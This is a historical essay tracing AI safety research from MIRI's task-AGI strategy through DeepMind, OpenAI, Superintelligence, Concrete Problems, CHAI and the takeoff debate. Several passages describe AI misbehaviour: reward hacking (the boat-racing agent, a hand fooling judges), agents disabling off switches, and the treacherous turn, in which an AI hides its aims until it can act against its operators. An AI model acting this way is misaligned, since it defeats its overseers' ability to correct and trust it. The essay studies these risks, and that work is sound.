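### From a sovereign AI to a limited task

While MIRI worked on the theory, it changed its mind about what kind of AI should come first. In 2004, Yudkowsky had proposed what researchers call a sovereign AI, which acts on its own judgement across the whole world, indefinitely. A task AGI, by contrast, carries out limited jobs that people give it. It may be extremely capable, but it does not decide what the future should be like.

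MIRI never announced the change, so its timing is only roughly known. In April 2013, MIRI still described a self-improving AI with humane values as a promising way to reduce the risk from AI and from every other possible catastrophe. Its 2017 strategy listed "Task-directed AGI" among the subjects it planned to write about, and in December 2017 it centred its account of how things might go well on task AGI. A year later, Soares hoped that new research might offer a way to tackle all the basic alignment problems, but he added in a note that he meant only the problems of limited tasks.

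In the December account, MIRI (2017) argued that nobody could yet say with confidence what the best long-run future would be. Anyone who rushed to fix one version in place would probably make catastrophic mistakes, both in choosing the goal and in building it into a machine. People would be in a rush if AGI could destroy humanity within a few decades, so MIRI wanted to deal with that danger first and leave the larger questions until there was time to think about them. It also expected every extra ability to make an AI harder to align. An AI that designs machines, for example, needs to know a great deal about materials, but it may not need a detailed understanding of what makes a human life go well.

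A limited task is not necessarily easier to define. To "cure this disease without harmful side effects", an AI would need to know much of what people care about in order to tell which side effects count as harmful. An agent's overall goals might even have a simpler mathematical description than the list of things it should leave alone. The better argument for a task AGI is that its mistakes can be temporary. If people are still in charge when the task is finished, they can correct what went wrong, whereas a sovereign with slightly wrong goals would go on pursuing them.

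The task MIRI had in mind was still enormous, because it had to be a pivotal act. Limiting the system's thinking would not limit its effect on the world, so Dai's complaint about the lack of consent applies here too.

### Eight steps back from a good future

In the December 2017 account, MIRI started from a good outcome, asked what would most likely have led to it, and repeated the question until it reached something that people could do at once. The chain has eight steps:

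1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future is and brings it about.
2. Before that, there is a stable period in which people can gain the knowledge and judgement to do this well. During this period they might also solve the alignment problem for fully autonomous AI.
3. For the period to be stable, someone must first end the acute risk that AGI will destroy humanity.
4. They do this with some new technology that reduces the risk.
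5. They develop that technology with the help of task AGI, which automates a fairly small set of jobs in science and engineering.
6. To do so, they build a minimal aligned AGI, with only the abilities that those jobs require.
7. The project that builds it has a lead over its rivals and a thorough understanding of how its own system thinks.
8. To make that understanding possible, leading researchers have deliberately chosen kinds of AI that are relatively easy to understand and align.

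MIRI's research was meant to help with the last step. MIRI did not expect people to be able to align most kinds of AI after building them without delays of several years, so they would have to start with a kind they could align.

The seventh step is the most demanding for the people involved. The developers would have to know which problem each part of the system was working on, and write down and check every assumption the system's safety depended on. They could change the system only in ways that preserved this understanding. The project would also need good security, a commitment to the common good, and enough of a lead to spend considerable time on safety. MIRI later explained that the project's managers would have to understand the danger, and that nontechnical managers must not object if the technical leaders needed to delete the code. MIRI knew of no project that met all these conditions.

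Some readers took the chain for MIRI's own plan. Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected them in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. The list described "what we'd be least surprised to see happen in the world" if things went well. MIRI was trying to become less confused about the eighth step, so that whoever developed AGI could choose a better design. It was not trying to develop AGI itself, though it had once meant to write the seed AI. But the chain still needed one project with a substantial lead, so Yudkowsky's older belief in the importance of the first superhuman AI had survived the change.

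The correction also matters because the chain describes how success would probably happen if it happened, not how likely success is. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of a good outcome is 5% and that 60% of good outcomes come about in this way. The chain is then the most likely route to success, but it has only a 3% chance of happening. Deciding whether MIRI's research was worthwhile would also require knowing how much it raised that 3%, and MIRI gave no estimate.

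Bensinger also had to explain the word "minimal". MIRI wanted developers to make the system as safe as they could and to give it no more abilities than it needed, but some readers had taken the word as advice to do as little alignment work as possible. When a reader suggested running a flawed system at a scale too small for the flaw to matter, the reply was that anyone who has to rely heavily on this with a first AGI is "probably in a really bad state". A good design would never look for solutions to problems that its makers did not want solved, instead of looking for them and failing for lack of hardware.

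Another reader, Issa, complained that MIRI had gone from planning a sovereign to planning a task AGI first without explaining why. This seems fair, since the December account contains reasons for the new view but no discussion of why MIRI had rejected them before. Bensinger said that MIRI still meant to publish more about its view of the wider strategy, but that it had often failed to put its thoughts into words it was comfortable publishing.

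### Engineering behind closed doors

In 2016 MIRI started a second research agenda, on how to align future systems descended from the machine learning of the time. It cut this work back in 2017, when the researchers responsible for it left for other projects. According to MIRI (2018), the problems were important but "less obviously tractable" than the others it was working on.

MIRI's senior staff had meanwhile decided that AGI might come sooner than they had thought. One reason was that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had beaten the best human players without any great new idea, which suggested that fewer breakthroughs might remain before AGI. In 2017 MIRI began to look for a replacement for machine learning rather than put more effort into it.

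Engineers train a neural network by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly makes small changes to the network's many internal numbers to improve its score. Soares compared this to natural selection, which favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes but produced people who want ice cream and use birth control. A network that scores well in training might likewise be pursuing something other than the score, and nobody could tell by looking at the numbers. MIRI therefore wanted "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", as widely applicable as gradient descent but understandable from the start. It did not expect them to match existing methods for speed or efficiency. Slower methods would have made the seventh step of the chain harder, because a project using them would need a larger lead.

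The new work was largely programming, much of it in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers. MIRI could now use good engineers as well as the unusual mathematicians it had relied on before. In 2017 it raised $5.85 million, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, with about 42% coming from donors who had profited from cryptocurrency. It spent just under $2.1 million that year and forecast budgets of $2.8 million for 2018 and $3.5 million for 2019. MIRI had planned to add ten researchers over 2018 and 2019, but by late 2018 its research staff had grown by two.

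Almost nobody outside MIRI knew what the engineers were building. From early 2017 MIRI published less and less, and in November 2018 Soares announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

Soares mainly worried that a better theory of how to align AI might also help people build it. Some safety ideas carry no such risk. Interval arithmetic, for example, guards against errors by having a computer track an upper and a lower limit for each number instead of one rounded value, but it doesn't speed anything up. Probability theory, by contrast, began as pure theory and later played a central part in the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought it could take years to find out whether an idea carried this risk.

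He also found that the worry got in the way of research. MIRI's researchers said they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Secrecy would also save the time they spent explaining half-finished ideas. Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, because it would make it harder to find new staff, get useful criticism and show donors that the work deserved support.

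Soares compared MIRI's early ideas to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electricity and magnetism but could express it only in hundreds of pages of notes. James Clerk Maxwell later reduced this to a few equations, and Soares thought most scientists could safely have waited for the equations. But Maxwell found them by reading Faraday, and under MIRI's policy, anyone who might have done the same for its ideas would have had to join the staff to read them.

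In the December 2020 update, MIRI (2020) quotes Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Progress was too slow, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. Soares did not know whether the cause was the theory, MIRI's execution of it, or the difficulty of the problem. Outsiders could not help him decide because they had not seen the work. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, about three and a half times as much as in 2017, though part of the increase came from moving staff out of Berkeley during the COVID-19 pandemic.

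Some research continued in public. Garrabrant published a new way of describing agents that does not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. Several people on the failed project left MIRI, while others tried to rescue the project or moved on to new experiments. Soares and Yudkowsky had not become more hopeful about other people's approaches to alignment. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted to have firmer plans to show its donors first.

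## How machine learning researchers and companies took up AI safety, 2010–2021

By 2018, when MIRI closed its research to outsiders, more people were working on AI safety outside MIRI than inside it. Few would have predicted this in 2011, when Alexander Kruel began interviewing experts about the risk. Among the experts who gave full figures, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2035, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. Most of the 37 experts seem to have found it implausible that such AI would lead to human extinction. Their dates were about as early as MIRI's, so they disagreed with MIRI mainly about the danger.

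### DeepMind and OpenAI

Shane Legg had warned Yudkowsky in 2008 that a small, cautious team would probably not finish first. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind in London to build AGI. His co-founders were Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer turned neuroscientist whom he had met at University College London, and Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. In an interview with McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalls that investors were confused when he told them the plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else.

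Legg talked about the danger of AI when doing so did not benefit him. In 2011 he called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", according to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. He told TIME that he often raised AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found that sort of thing "completely bonkers". He also led DeepMind's AGI safety team.

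Hassabis expected to manage the risk much as Yudkowsky had once hoped to. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, that Hassabis imagined gathering the best scientists in one secluded project, like the Manhattan Project, to build a safe superintelligence. Mallaby says that Hassabis never belonged to the Singularity crowd but shared its belief that a single dominant project offered the best chance of safe AI (quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*).

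DeepMind needed far more money than its first investors would provide. In January 2014 Google bought it for £400 million and agreed to create a board to review the safety and ethics of its work. Elon Musk had also tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computing power, as Mallaby recounted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. The sale to Google frightened Musk into launching a rival, according to Fortune (2026).

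His partner was Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, he emailed Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In December, they and several others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, meant to develop AI to benefit humanity and share its work. According to Fortune (2025), Altman later said that people had been afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he wanted to start an AGI effort.

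OpenAI's founding ended Hassabis's hope of a single project. He was also angry because Musk and another OpenAI backer, Reid Hoffman, had heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board before helping to start a competitor. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that the founders of every early AI lab began by saying that they mustn't destroy humanity. He also thought that Musk wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century. A founder could have both motives, so the founders' stated reasons are hard to weigh. Legg's are the most convincing because he gave them when doing so was likely to make people respect him less.

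OpenAI chose openness to keep one company from controlling AI, but openness could also worsen a race to build it. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if everyone publishes code and scientific ideas, rivals stay close together, which leaves the leader less time for safety methods that cause delay. He favoured openness about safety methods and a project's goals, but was much less sure about other kinds. OpenAI moved in this direction in its 2018 charter, where it said it expected to publish less in future. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. This promise was a sensible response to the danger of a race, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified.

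### Did MIRI's warnings start the race?

Wei Dai thinks MIRI brought this about. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he argues that its plan to build a Friendly AI predictably inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join in, and made it very hard for anyone calling for a pause to attract attention or money. He cites an article that says Legg learned of AGI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Alton notes in *The end is nigh* that Altman has said Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

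Steven Byrnes replies that Dai conflates two decisions MIRI could have made separately, to try to build a Friendly AI and to tell the world how much superhuman AI would matter. Byrnes doubts that Hassabis founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, and guesses that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful. Talks and introductions probably brought superhuman AI closer, but they also helped create the field of alignment. Dai himself had urged MIRI in 2004 to do more to publicize the danger.

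MIRI probably didn't give Legg or Hassabis the ambition to build AI, but it did help DeepMind raise money. Legg told TIME that he formed his forecast of human-level AI after reading Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens. Hassabis met Thiel in 2010 at MIRI's Singularity Summit and pitched DeepMind to him at Thiel's house the next day. Thiel invested $2 million, and Mallaby says that nobody else would have invested. Jaan Tallinn, another MIRI supporter, invested in later rounds.

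Byrnes is right that these were acts of publicity and networking. But the two decisions were less separate than he suggests, because the ideas MIRI publicized included a reason to build superhuman AI. Anyone who believed that the first superhuman AI would decide the future, and that nobody could prevent its creation, had reason to want a careful project to build it first. Altman used almost exactly this reasoning in his email to Musk.

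Dai's claim is weaker if it means there would have been no race without MIRI. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that Ilya Sutskever helped create before he became OpenAI's chief scientist, recognized objects in photographs far better than earlier programs had. Large companies were already hiring researchers in the field and would have kept hiring them without MIRI. MIRI probably had more effect on when the first AGI companies appeared and what their founders worried about.

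### *Superintelligence*

In his 2015 blog post, Altman recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press had published the year before. The book kept most of MIRI's argument, including the claims about goals and resources now called the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. Bostrom thought the takeoff would probably be explosive once it began.

He expressed its speed as a fraction:

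rate of improvement = effort applied to improving the AI ÷ difficulty of improving it.

At first, people supply the effort to improve the AI. Past Yudkowsky's threshold, which Bostrom called the crossover, the AI supplies most of it. Its ability then grows exponentially if the difficulty of improving it stays the same. If the difficulty doubles whenever the ability does, the two cancel out and the ability grows at a constant rate. The outcome therefore depends on how the difficulty changes, which nobody knew.

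Bostrom also argued that whether one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the usual gap between competitors. In past technology races, that gap had run from a few months to a few years. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leading project will probably go through it alone and gain the advantage. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. A takeoff of months or a few years could lead to either outcome.

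One objection to the idea that the first superhuman AI would take over the world is that the United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to do so. Bostrom answered that an AI might lack the things that restrain governments, such as dislike of risk, moral rules and the need to keep many people in agreement. But he presented a single winner as one possibility and gave a chapter to a world of many competing AIs. He also discussed enhancing humans and emulating brains as other routes to superintelligence.

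Bostrom was as pessimistic about testing as Yudkowsky. A weak AI with bad goals would have a reason to cooperate until it was too strong for anyone to stop. Bostrom called the change in behaviour that would follow a "treacherous turn". Good behaviour in the laboratory might therefore become weaker evidence of good goals as the AI became more intelligent.

Readers of Yudkowsky already knew most of this, so the content alone can't explain why it now reached academics. Bostrom was an Oxford professor writing for a university press, and he set out objections and alternatives at length. In its mid-2014 plan, MIRI said that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT were having substantial success with the public, partly because of their universities and impressive advisers. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, was raising the subject with colleagues at conferences. Machine learning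 had also started to work, and researchers whose own programs had improved a great deal in two years were likely to find a warning about clever machines less strange.

Many researchers remained unconvinced. Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's deep learning team, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) describes a search for sophisticated arguments that the risk wasn't worth preparing for. GiveWell thought the arguments it collected were mostly weak, and agreed with Russell that many missed the point. Critics kept attacking the idea of conscious, hostile machines, whereas Bostrom was worried about a machine that faithfully pursued a badly stated goal.

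GiveWell's own objections were better. It argued that AIs that only analyse papers and propose experiments might transform the world before anyone built a general agent, and that the risks would then look quite different. It also questioned whether an AI would pass quickly through the human range, since chess programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating the world champion.

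### Puerto Rico and the first grants

The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark had founded with Tallinn and others in 2014, held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. It brought MIRI's staff and Bostrom together with leading AI researchers. An open letter from the conference called for research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". Hassabis, Legg and Musk signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known researchers in deep learning.

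The letter was easy to sign because it asked for little agreement. An attached list of research topics included the loss of control over advanced AI, but also driverless cars, privacy and unemployment. GiveWell wasn't sure how many signatories thought the loss of control deserved research. It reasoned that if they did, this was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they had signed without meaning it, the people best placed to examine the problem were neglecting it, which was also a reason for concern. This reasoning is too convenient, because neither answer could have been reassuring. LeCun later became one of the most prominent critics of the idea that AI might cause extinction.

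The letter had a clearer effect on funding. Within days, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, enough to fund both MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute for five years at their annual budgets of about $1 million each. The Future of Life Institute invited proposals on four problems in computer science: how to check that a system meets its specification (verification), how to check that the specification is the right one (validity), how to protect the system from deliberate interference (security), and how people can keep charge of it once it is running (control).

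Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 the institute announced 37 grants totalling about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy. The largest, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre under Bostrom for research on strategy and policy. Russell received about $340,000 to study how a machine could learn human values, and MIRI received $250,000. Much of the rest went to university computer scientists who had never worked with MIRI.

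That June, answering questions online in his second week as MIRI's director, Soares said that in five years the interest might turn out to have been a nice fad, or billions of dollars might be flowing into the field. MIRI had three researchers, with a fourth about to start. He expected the new grants to fund many people to work on long-term safety, but knew of nobody outside MIRI working towards a theory of highly reliable advanced agents.

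### Five problems and a cleaning robot

The new researchers needed problems they could work on with the methods they knew. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from June 2016, offered five. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, wrote it with Chris Olah, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. Between them, the six worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They mentioned Bostrom's book but thought they could discuss accidents more precisely without its extreme cases. Their main example was a robot that cleans an office.

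| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because the shortest route goes through it |
| Reward hacking | Cover a mess, or switch off its camera, because it earns its reward when it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers, because its owners have no time to check every item |
| Safe exploration | Push a wet mop into an electrical socket while it is trying out ways to mop |
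| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

In the first two cases, the designers have given the robot the wrong goal. In the oversight case, they can recognize what they want but can't check for it often enough. The last two can occur even with a correct goal, because the robot is still learning or has moved somewhere new. For each problem, the paper reviewed existing methods and suggested experiments a small team could run.

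An earlier example of side effects, on a much larger scale, is the story Bostrom retold of an AI that uses up the solar system to solve the Riemann Hypothesis. Like that AI, a robot may break a vase in its path because its goal doesn't mention the vase. Suppose the robot earns 100 points for crossing a room and loses one for every second it takes. The route through the vase takes 10 seconds and the route round it takes 12, so the robot scores 90 if it breaks the vase and 88 if it doesn't. A penalty of more than 2 points for breaking the vase would make the robot go round it.

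The designers want a general penalty because they can't list everything the robot shouldn't break. The obvious one penalizes any difference between the room now and the room when the robot started, but this gives the robot a reason to stop people from changing the room. Comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing avoids this fault, but the robot must then predict that alternative, and someone must decide which differences count. Alexander Turner and colleagues later tried penalizing an agent for any change in its ability to achieve other goals, even ones chosen at random. This discourages both breaking things and gathering power, so it brought back part of the older concern in a form that people could test in simple games.

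The smaller version was very useful to researchers because they could build the room, try a penalty, watch it fail and compare it with somebody else's. In 2017 a DeepMind team that included Legg published a set of such tests, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in which an agent moves around a small grid. In one grid, the agent could press a button that disabled its own off switch. The agent sees one score, and a second, hidden score measures what the experimenters really want. Two standard learning programs did well on the visible score and badly on the hidden one.

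Whoever designs a gridworld test already knows what the agent might break. A superhuman planner would search through actions that nobody had considered, and could find effects that the penalty for side effects failed to measure. A penalty that protects the vase in a thousand rooms may never have been tested against such a search. The damage in this example can also be made good by buying another vase.

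Reward hacking changed in a similar way. In the older version, a machine built to maximize the number in its reward channel takes control of the channel, then of anything that might interfere with it, including people. The new version soon had a real example, which OpenAI described in December 2016. OpenAI had trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet the program scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

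In 2020 an OpenAI team measured this effect by training a language model to write summaries that a second model, trained to imitate human judges, would rate highly. With moderate training, people also liked the summaries better. With much more, the second model's ratings kept rising while people's ratings fell. Bostrom's machine was hypothetical and could not be tested this way, but the result supports his basic point that a goal which is nearly right can fail when a system pursues it hard enough. But the boat could not detect that anyone disapproved of its behavior, and it hid nothing, so its makers could see what had gone wrong by watching the film. *Concrete Problems* offered little help with the older problem of a system that can predict its makers would stop it.

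### Russell's centre at Berkeley

Russell kept closer to the original concern. In August 2016 he opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy over five years. He thought the whole field had defined its aim badly. AI researchers built machines to achieve a given goal as well as possible, which is dangerous if the goal is wrong. He wanted machines to be uncertain about what people want and to learn it from what people do.

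He started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program is given the reward and has to find the behaviour that maximises it. Russell and Andrew Ng had shown in 2000 that more than one reward always fits the observed behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for every outcome fits anything a person does, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Programs therefore need extra assumptions to choose between the possible rewards.

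A robot that simply copied the reward it inferred from watching a woman make coffee every morning would also make the mistake of wanting coffee itself. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues avoided this in 2016 by treating the task as a two-player game. The human and the robot are both scored by the human's preferences, but only the human knows them. The robot therefore does best by learning those preferences, and the human has a reason to teach it.

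The same group applied this idea to the off-switch problem, which Yudkowsky had raised with Steinhardt in 2013. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has, by its estimate, a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, and its owner allows the action if it is good but switches the robot off if it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot leaves the off switch alone because the owner's decision gives it information about whether the action is good.

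This result needs no wrapper and no rule against touching the switch, so it improves on Steinhardt's suggestion. But it depends on the robot doubting that its action is good. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting when *e* is below 40%. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good expects 9.8 from acting and 9.9 − 10*e* from waiting, so it will defer only to an owner who is wrong less than 1% of the time. Ryan Carey of MIRI showed in 2017 that a robot with a mistaken model of human preferences could become confident for bad reasons and ignore the switch, just when the owner would need it most.

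Human irrationality also makes it hard to infer what people want from what they do. A man who loses at chess may want to lose, or he may want to win and play badly. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't settle such questions, even if one prefers the simplest explanation. One must also assume something about how people make mistakes.

### Prosaic alignment and human preferences

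Paul Christiano had often taken part in MIRI's workshops, but he came to expect a different kind of AI. In a 2016 essay he argued that people might build what he called prosaic AGI, using larger versions of existing neural networks without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, researchers knew roughly what they would have to align and could start at once, and much of their work would probably still be useful if AGI came some other way. If such systems turned out to be impossible to align, a clear demonstration of this would help persuade people not to build them. Christiano also expected a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky did, and he didn't want a solution that required one AI to take over the world.

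At about this time, MIRI was looking for a replacement for machine learning, whereas Christiano's programme assumed that people would use machine learning to build advanced AI. Christiano was right about what people would build, but this doesn't show that anyone can align it. Soares's objection still applied, since a network that does well in training may be pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend.

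*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which Christiano published in 2017 with Amodei, Legg and others from OpenAI and DeepMind, gave the approach its first important result. The researchers wanted a simulated robot with one leg to do a backflip. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip but easy to recognize one. So they showed a person pairs of video clips a second or two long and asked which looked more like a backflip. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score *r* that matched these choices, using the rule

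chance that the person prefers clip A = e^*r*(A) ÷ (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. The robot then practised with the reward model scoring its attempts instead of a human judge, and the new attempts supplied more clips to compare. It learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

The experiment addressed the oversight problem by having people judge less than 1% of what the program did. Another trial showed the method's main weakness. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera instead, because the judges rewarded it when it looked like it was holding the ball. This was Yudkowsky's smiley-face problem on a very small scale, and in 2017 it could easily be fixed by adding depth cues to the picture.

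An AI's work is much harder to judge when it is too complicated for people to follow, as Yudkowsky had argued against Karnofsky in 2012. Christiano proposed that people use AI assistants to judge other AIs, train better assistants on those judgements, and repeat the process. In 2018 he, Geoffrey Irving and Amodei suggested having two AIs argue in front of a human judge, hoping that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. Dai doubted that an AI could reliably defer to people on philosophical questions, since it might not recognize such questions. These proposals depended on claims about systems much more capable than any that existed, so they were nearly as hard to test as MIRI's theories.

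### Why researchers joined

Money for universities and companies soon exceeded anything MIRI had received. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, eight times its three-year grant to MIRI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy also gave about $1.3 million to Percy Liang's group at Stanford and $2.4 million to Bengio's institute in Montreal. In 2018 it began funding doctoral students, starting with seven at a cost of about $1.1 million. Students also gained places to present their results. Steinhardt and others organized a workshop on reliable machine learning at a major conference in 2016, and regular workshops on AI safety followed at other conferences.

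Bostrom noted in 2017 that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because papers build a reputation, and that this probably matters most to the most talented young people. A better way to avoid side effects in a grid world could become a paper within a year. The problems MIRI worked on took much longer to learn, few reviewers understood them, and from 2018 MIRI usually kept its results private.

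Researchers also no longer had to agree about superintelligence before they could work together. Someone who thought AI might destroy humanity and someone who wanted reliable warehouse robots could both study distributional shift. In a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers by AI Impacts and its collaborators, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Yet 48% wanted society to give research on AI's risks more priority, and only 12% wanted less. Companies had their own reason to pay for the work, because a product that does what its users want is worth more.

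These incentives favoured problems that researchers could measure on existing systems. They could not measure Bostrom's treacherous turn because no program in 2016 was aware of being tested. Nobody could therefore check whether a program behaved differently when it thought it was unobserved. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, some of them at MIRI, restated the problem for machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They described how training might produce a network that has its own goal and performs well to avoid further changes to that goal, but they had no example of such a network.

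## One decisive moment or a gradual transition: the dispute of 2016–2022 and the evidence since

Researchers who studied existing AI systems hoped to find problems such as reward hacking in weak systems, work out remedies, and apply them to stronger ones. That takes time, and on MIRI's older view there might be very little, because one AI could go from harmless to unbeatable within weeks.

If a fast takeoff happens inside one project, the future depends on what that project's AI is like, and only work finished beforehand can help. If the takeoff lasts years, "the first superhuman AI" may not refer to any particular system. Companies will copy each other, governments can pass laws, and researchers will have AIs of nearly human ability to study and work with. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Paul Christiano wrote that he was planning for a world that weaker AIs had already transformed,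 while others were planning for one much like 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### A test for slow takeoff

Christiano called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling it in one takes 100%. Even a slow takeoff would therefore bring much faster growth than any in modern history. AI Impacts notes that Bostrom used "slow" only for takeoffs that last decades or centuries, and "moderate" for those that last months or years.

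History mostly fits Christiano's expectation. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are very rough, so even these exceptions may not be real.

However, *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows that a takeoff can, oddly, count as fast under Christiano's test even if AI-driven output grows at a steady rate. The paper splits the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI drives 1% of output, and that this part quadruples every year while the rest grows by 3%. If total output starts at 100, it is 106 after one year, 121 after two, 172 after three and 367 after four. It more than doubles in the fourth year, and no earlier four-year period had doubled it, so the takeoff counts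 as fast. If the AI part only doubled every year, the whole economy would never quite double in one year, and the takeoff would count as slow.

### The worse version comes first

Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect as a good one. He concluded that before anyone could build an AI capable of taking over the world, somebody would have built a weaker one that transformed it. The profit motive makes this more likely, because if a project can raise enough money to train the stronger AI, someone could have profited by spending half as much on a weaker one six months earlier. Christiano thought most technologies had followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

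Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in an online chat in September 2021, after Yudkowsky had gone through Christiano's case line by line. Yudkowsky granted that a worse version always comes first, but said that it might come only slightly earlier or be no use. He gave the example of Fermi's team, who had an almost critical nuclear pile one hour before they had a critical one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, he argued, but none was an aeroplane that flew 80% slower. He also said that nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions.

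Bitcoin is a weak example because it shows only that one product can far surpass its predecessors. Christiano's claim was about the AI industry as a whole, and Yudkowsky conceded that whole industries do sometimes make money on the way to their greatest achievement. Yudkowsky's much better example was an AI that wants to act against its operators. It will do nothing while it can hide only 95% of its activity, because it expects them to catch it, but it will strike once it can hide everything. Its behaviour could therefore change suddenly even if its skill at hiding grew smoothly, a change Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

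Yudkowsky also disliked measuring AI's effects by world output. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy caused the rest of the delay. Even if AIs could build houses, he argued, the laws that stop people from building them would stop the AIs too. He was probably right that laws would hold back growth. If so, slow growth is weak evidence about how close anyone is to a dangerous AI.

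Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison with chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours but who have achieved almost nothing that we have. He answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science, whereas companies will make each version of their AI as useful as they can. He thought an AI at the chimpanzee's stage, if designed to be useful, could almost certainly have dominated the world of 2018.

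Yudkowsky replied that the comparison with human evolution still shows what is possible. Adding a modest number of genes to an ape's brain produced an animal that can build nuclear power plants, so at least one small change brings many abilities at once. AI researchers might find such a change before weaker systems had transformed the economy. But human evolution doesn't show that they would, and Yudkowsky's argument for a fast takeoff depended on their doing so.

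They also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano expected that AI would at some point make the whole field, people included, twice as fast at improving AI. The next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. If each took half as long as the one before, they would all fit into a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months). His slow takeoff therefore also ends in an explosion, but people could see it coming. He asked why AI should overtake human researchers only when it could double its ability in ten seconds, rather than when doubling took about a year.

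Yudkowsky returned to the example of the reactor, where raising *k* from 0.999 to 1.001 makes an enormous difference. But Fermi's team had plenty of warning, because they measured the reaction growing as they built the reactor. Each fission leads to a total of 2 fissions, including itself, when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

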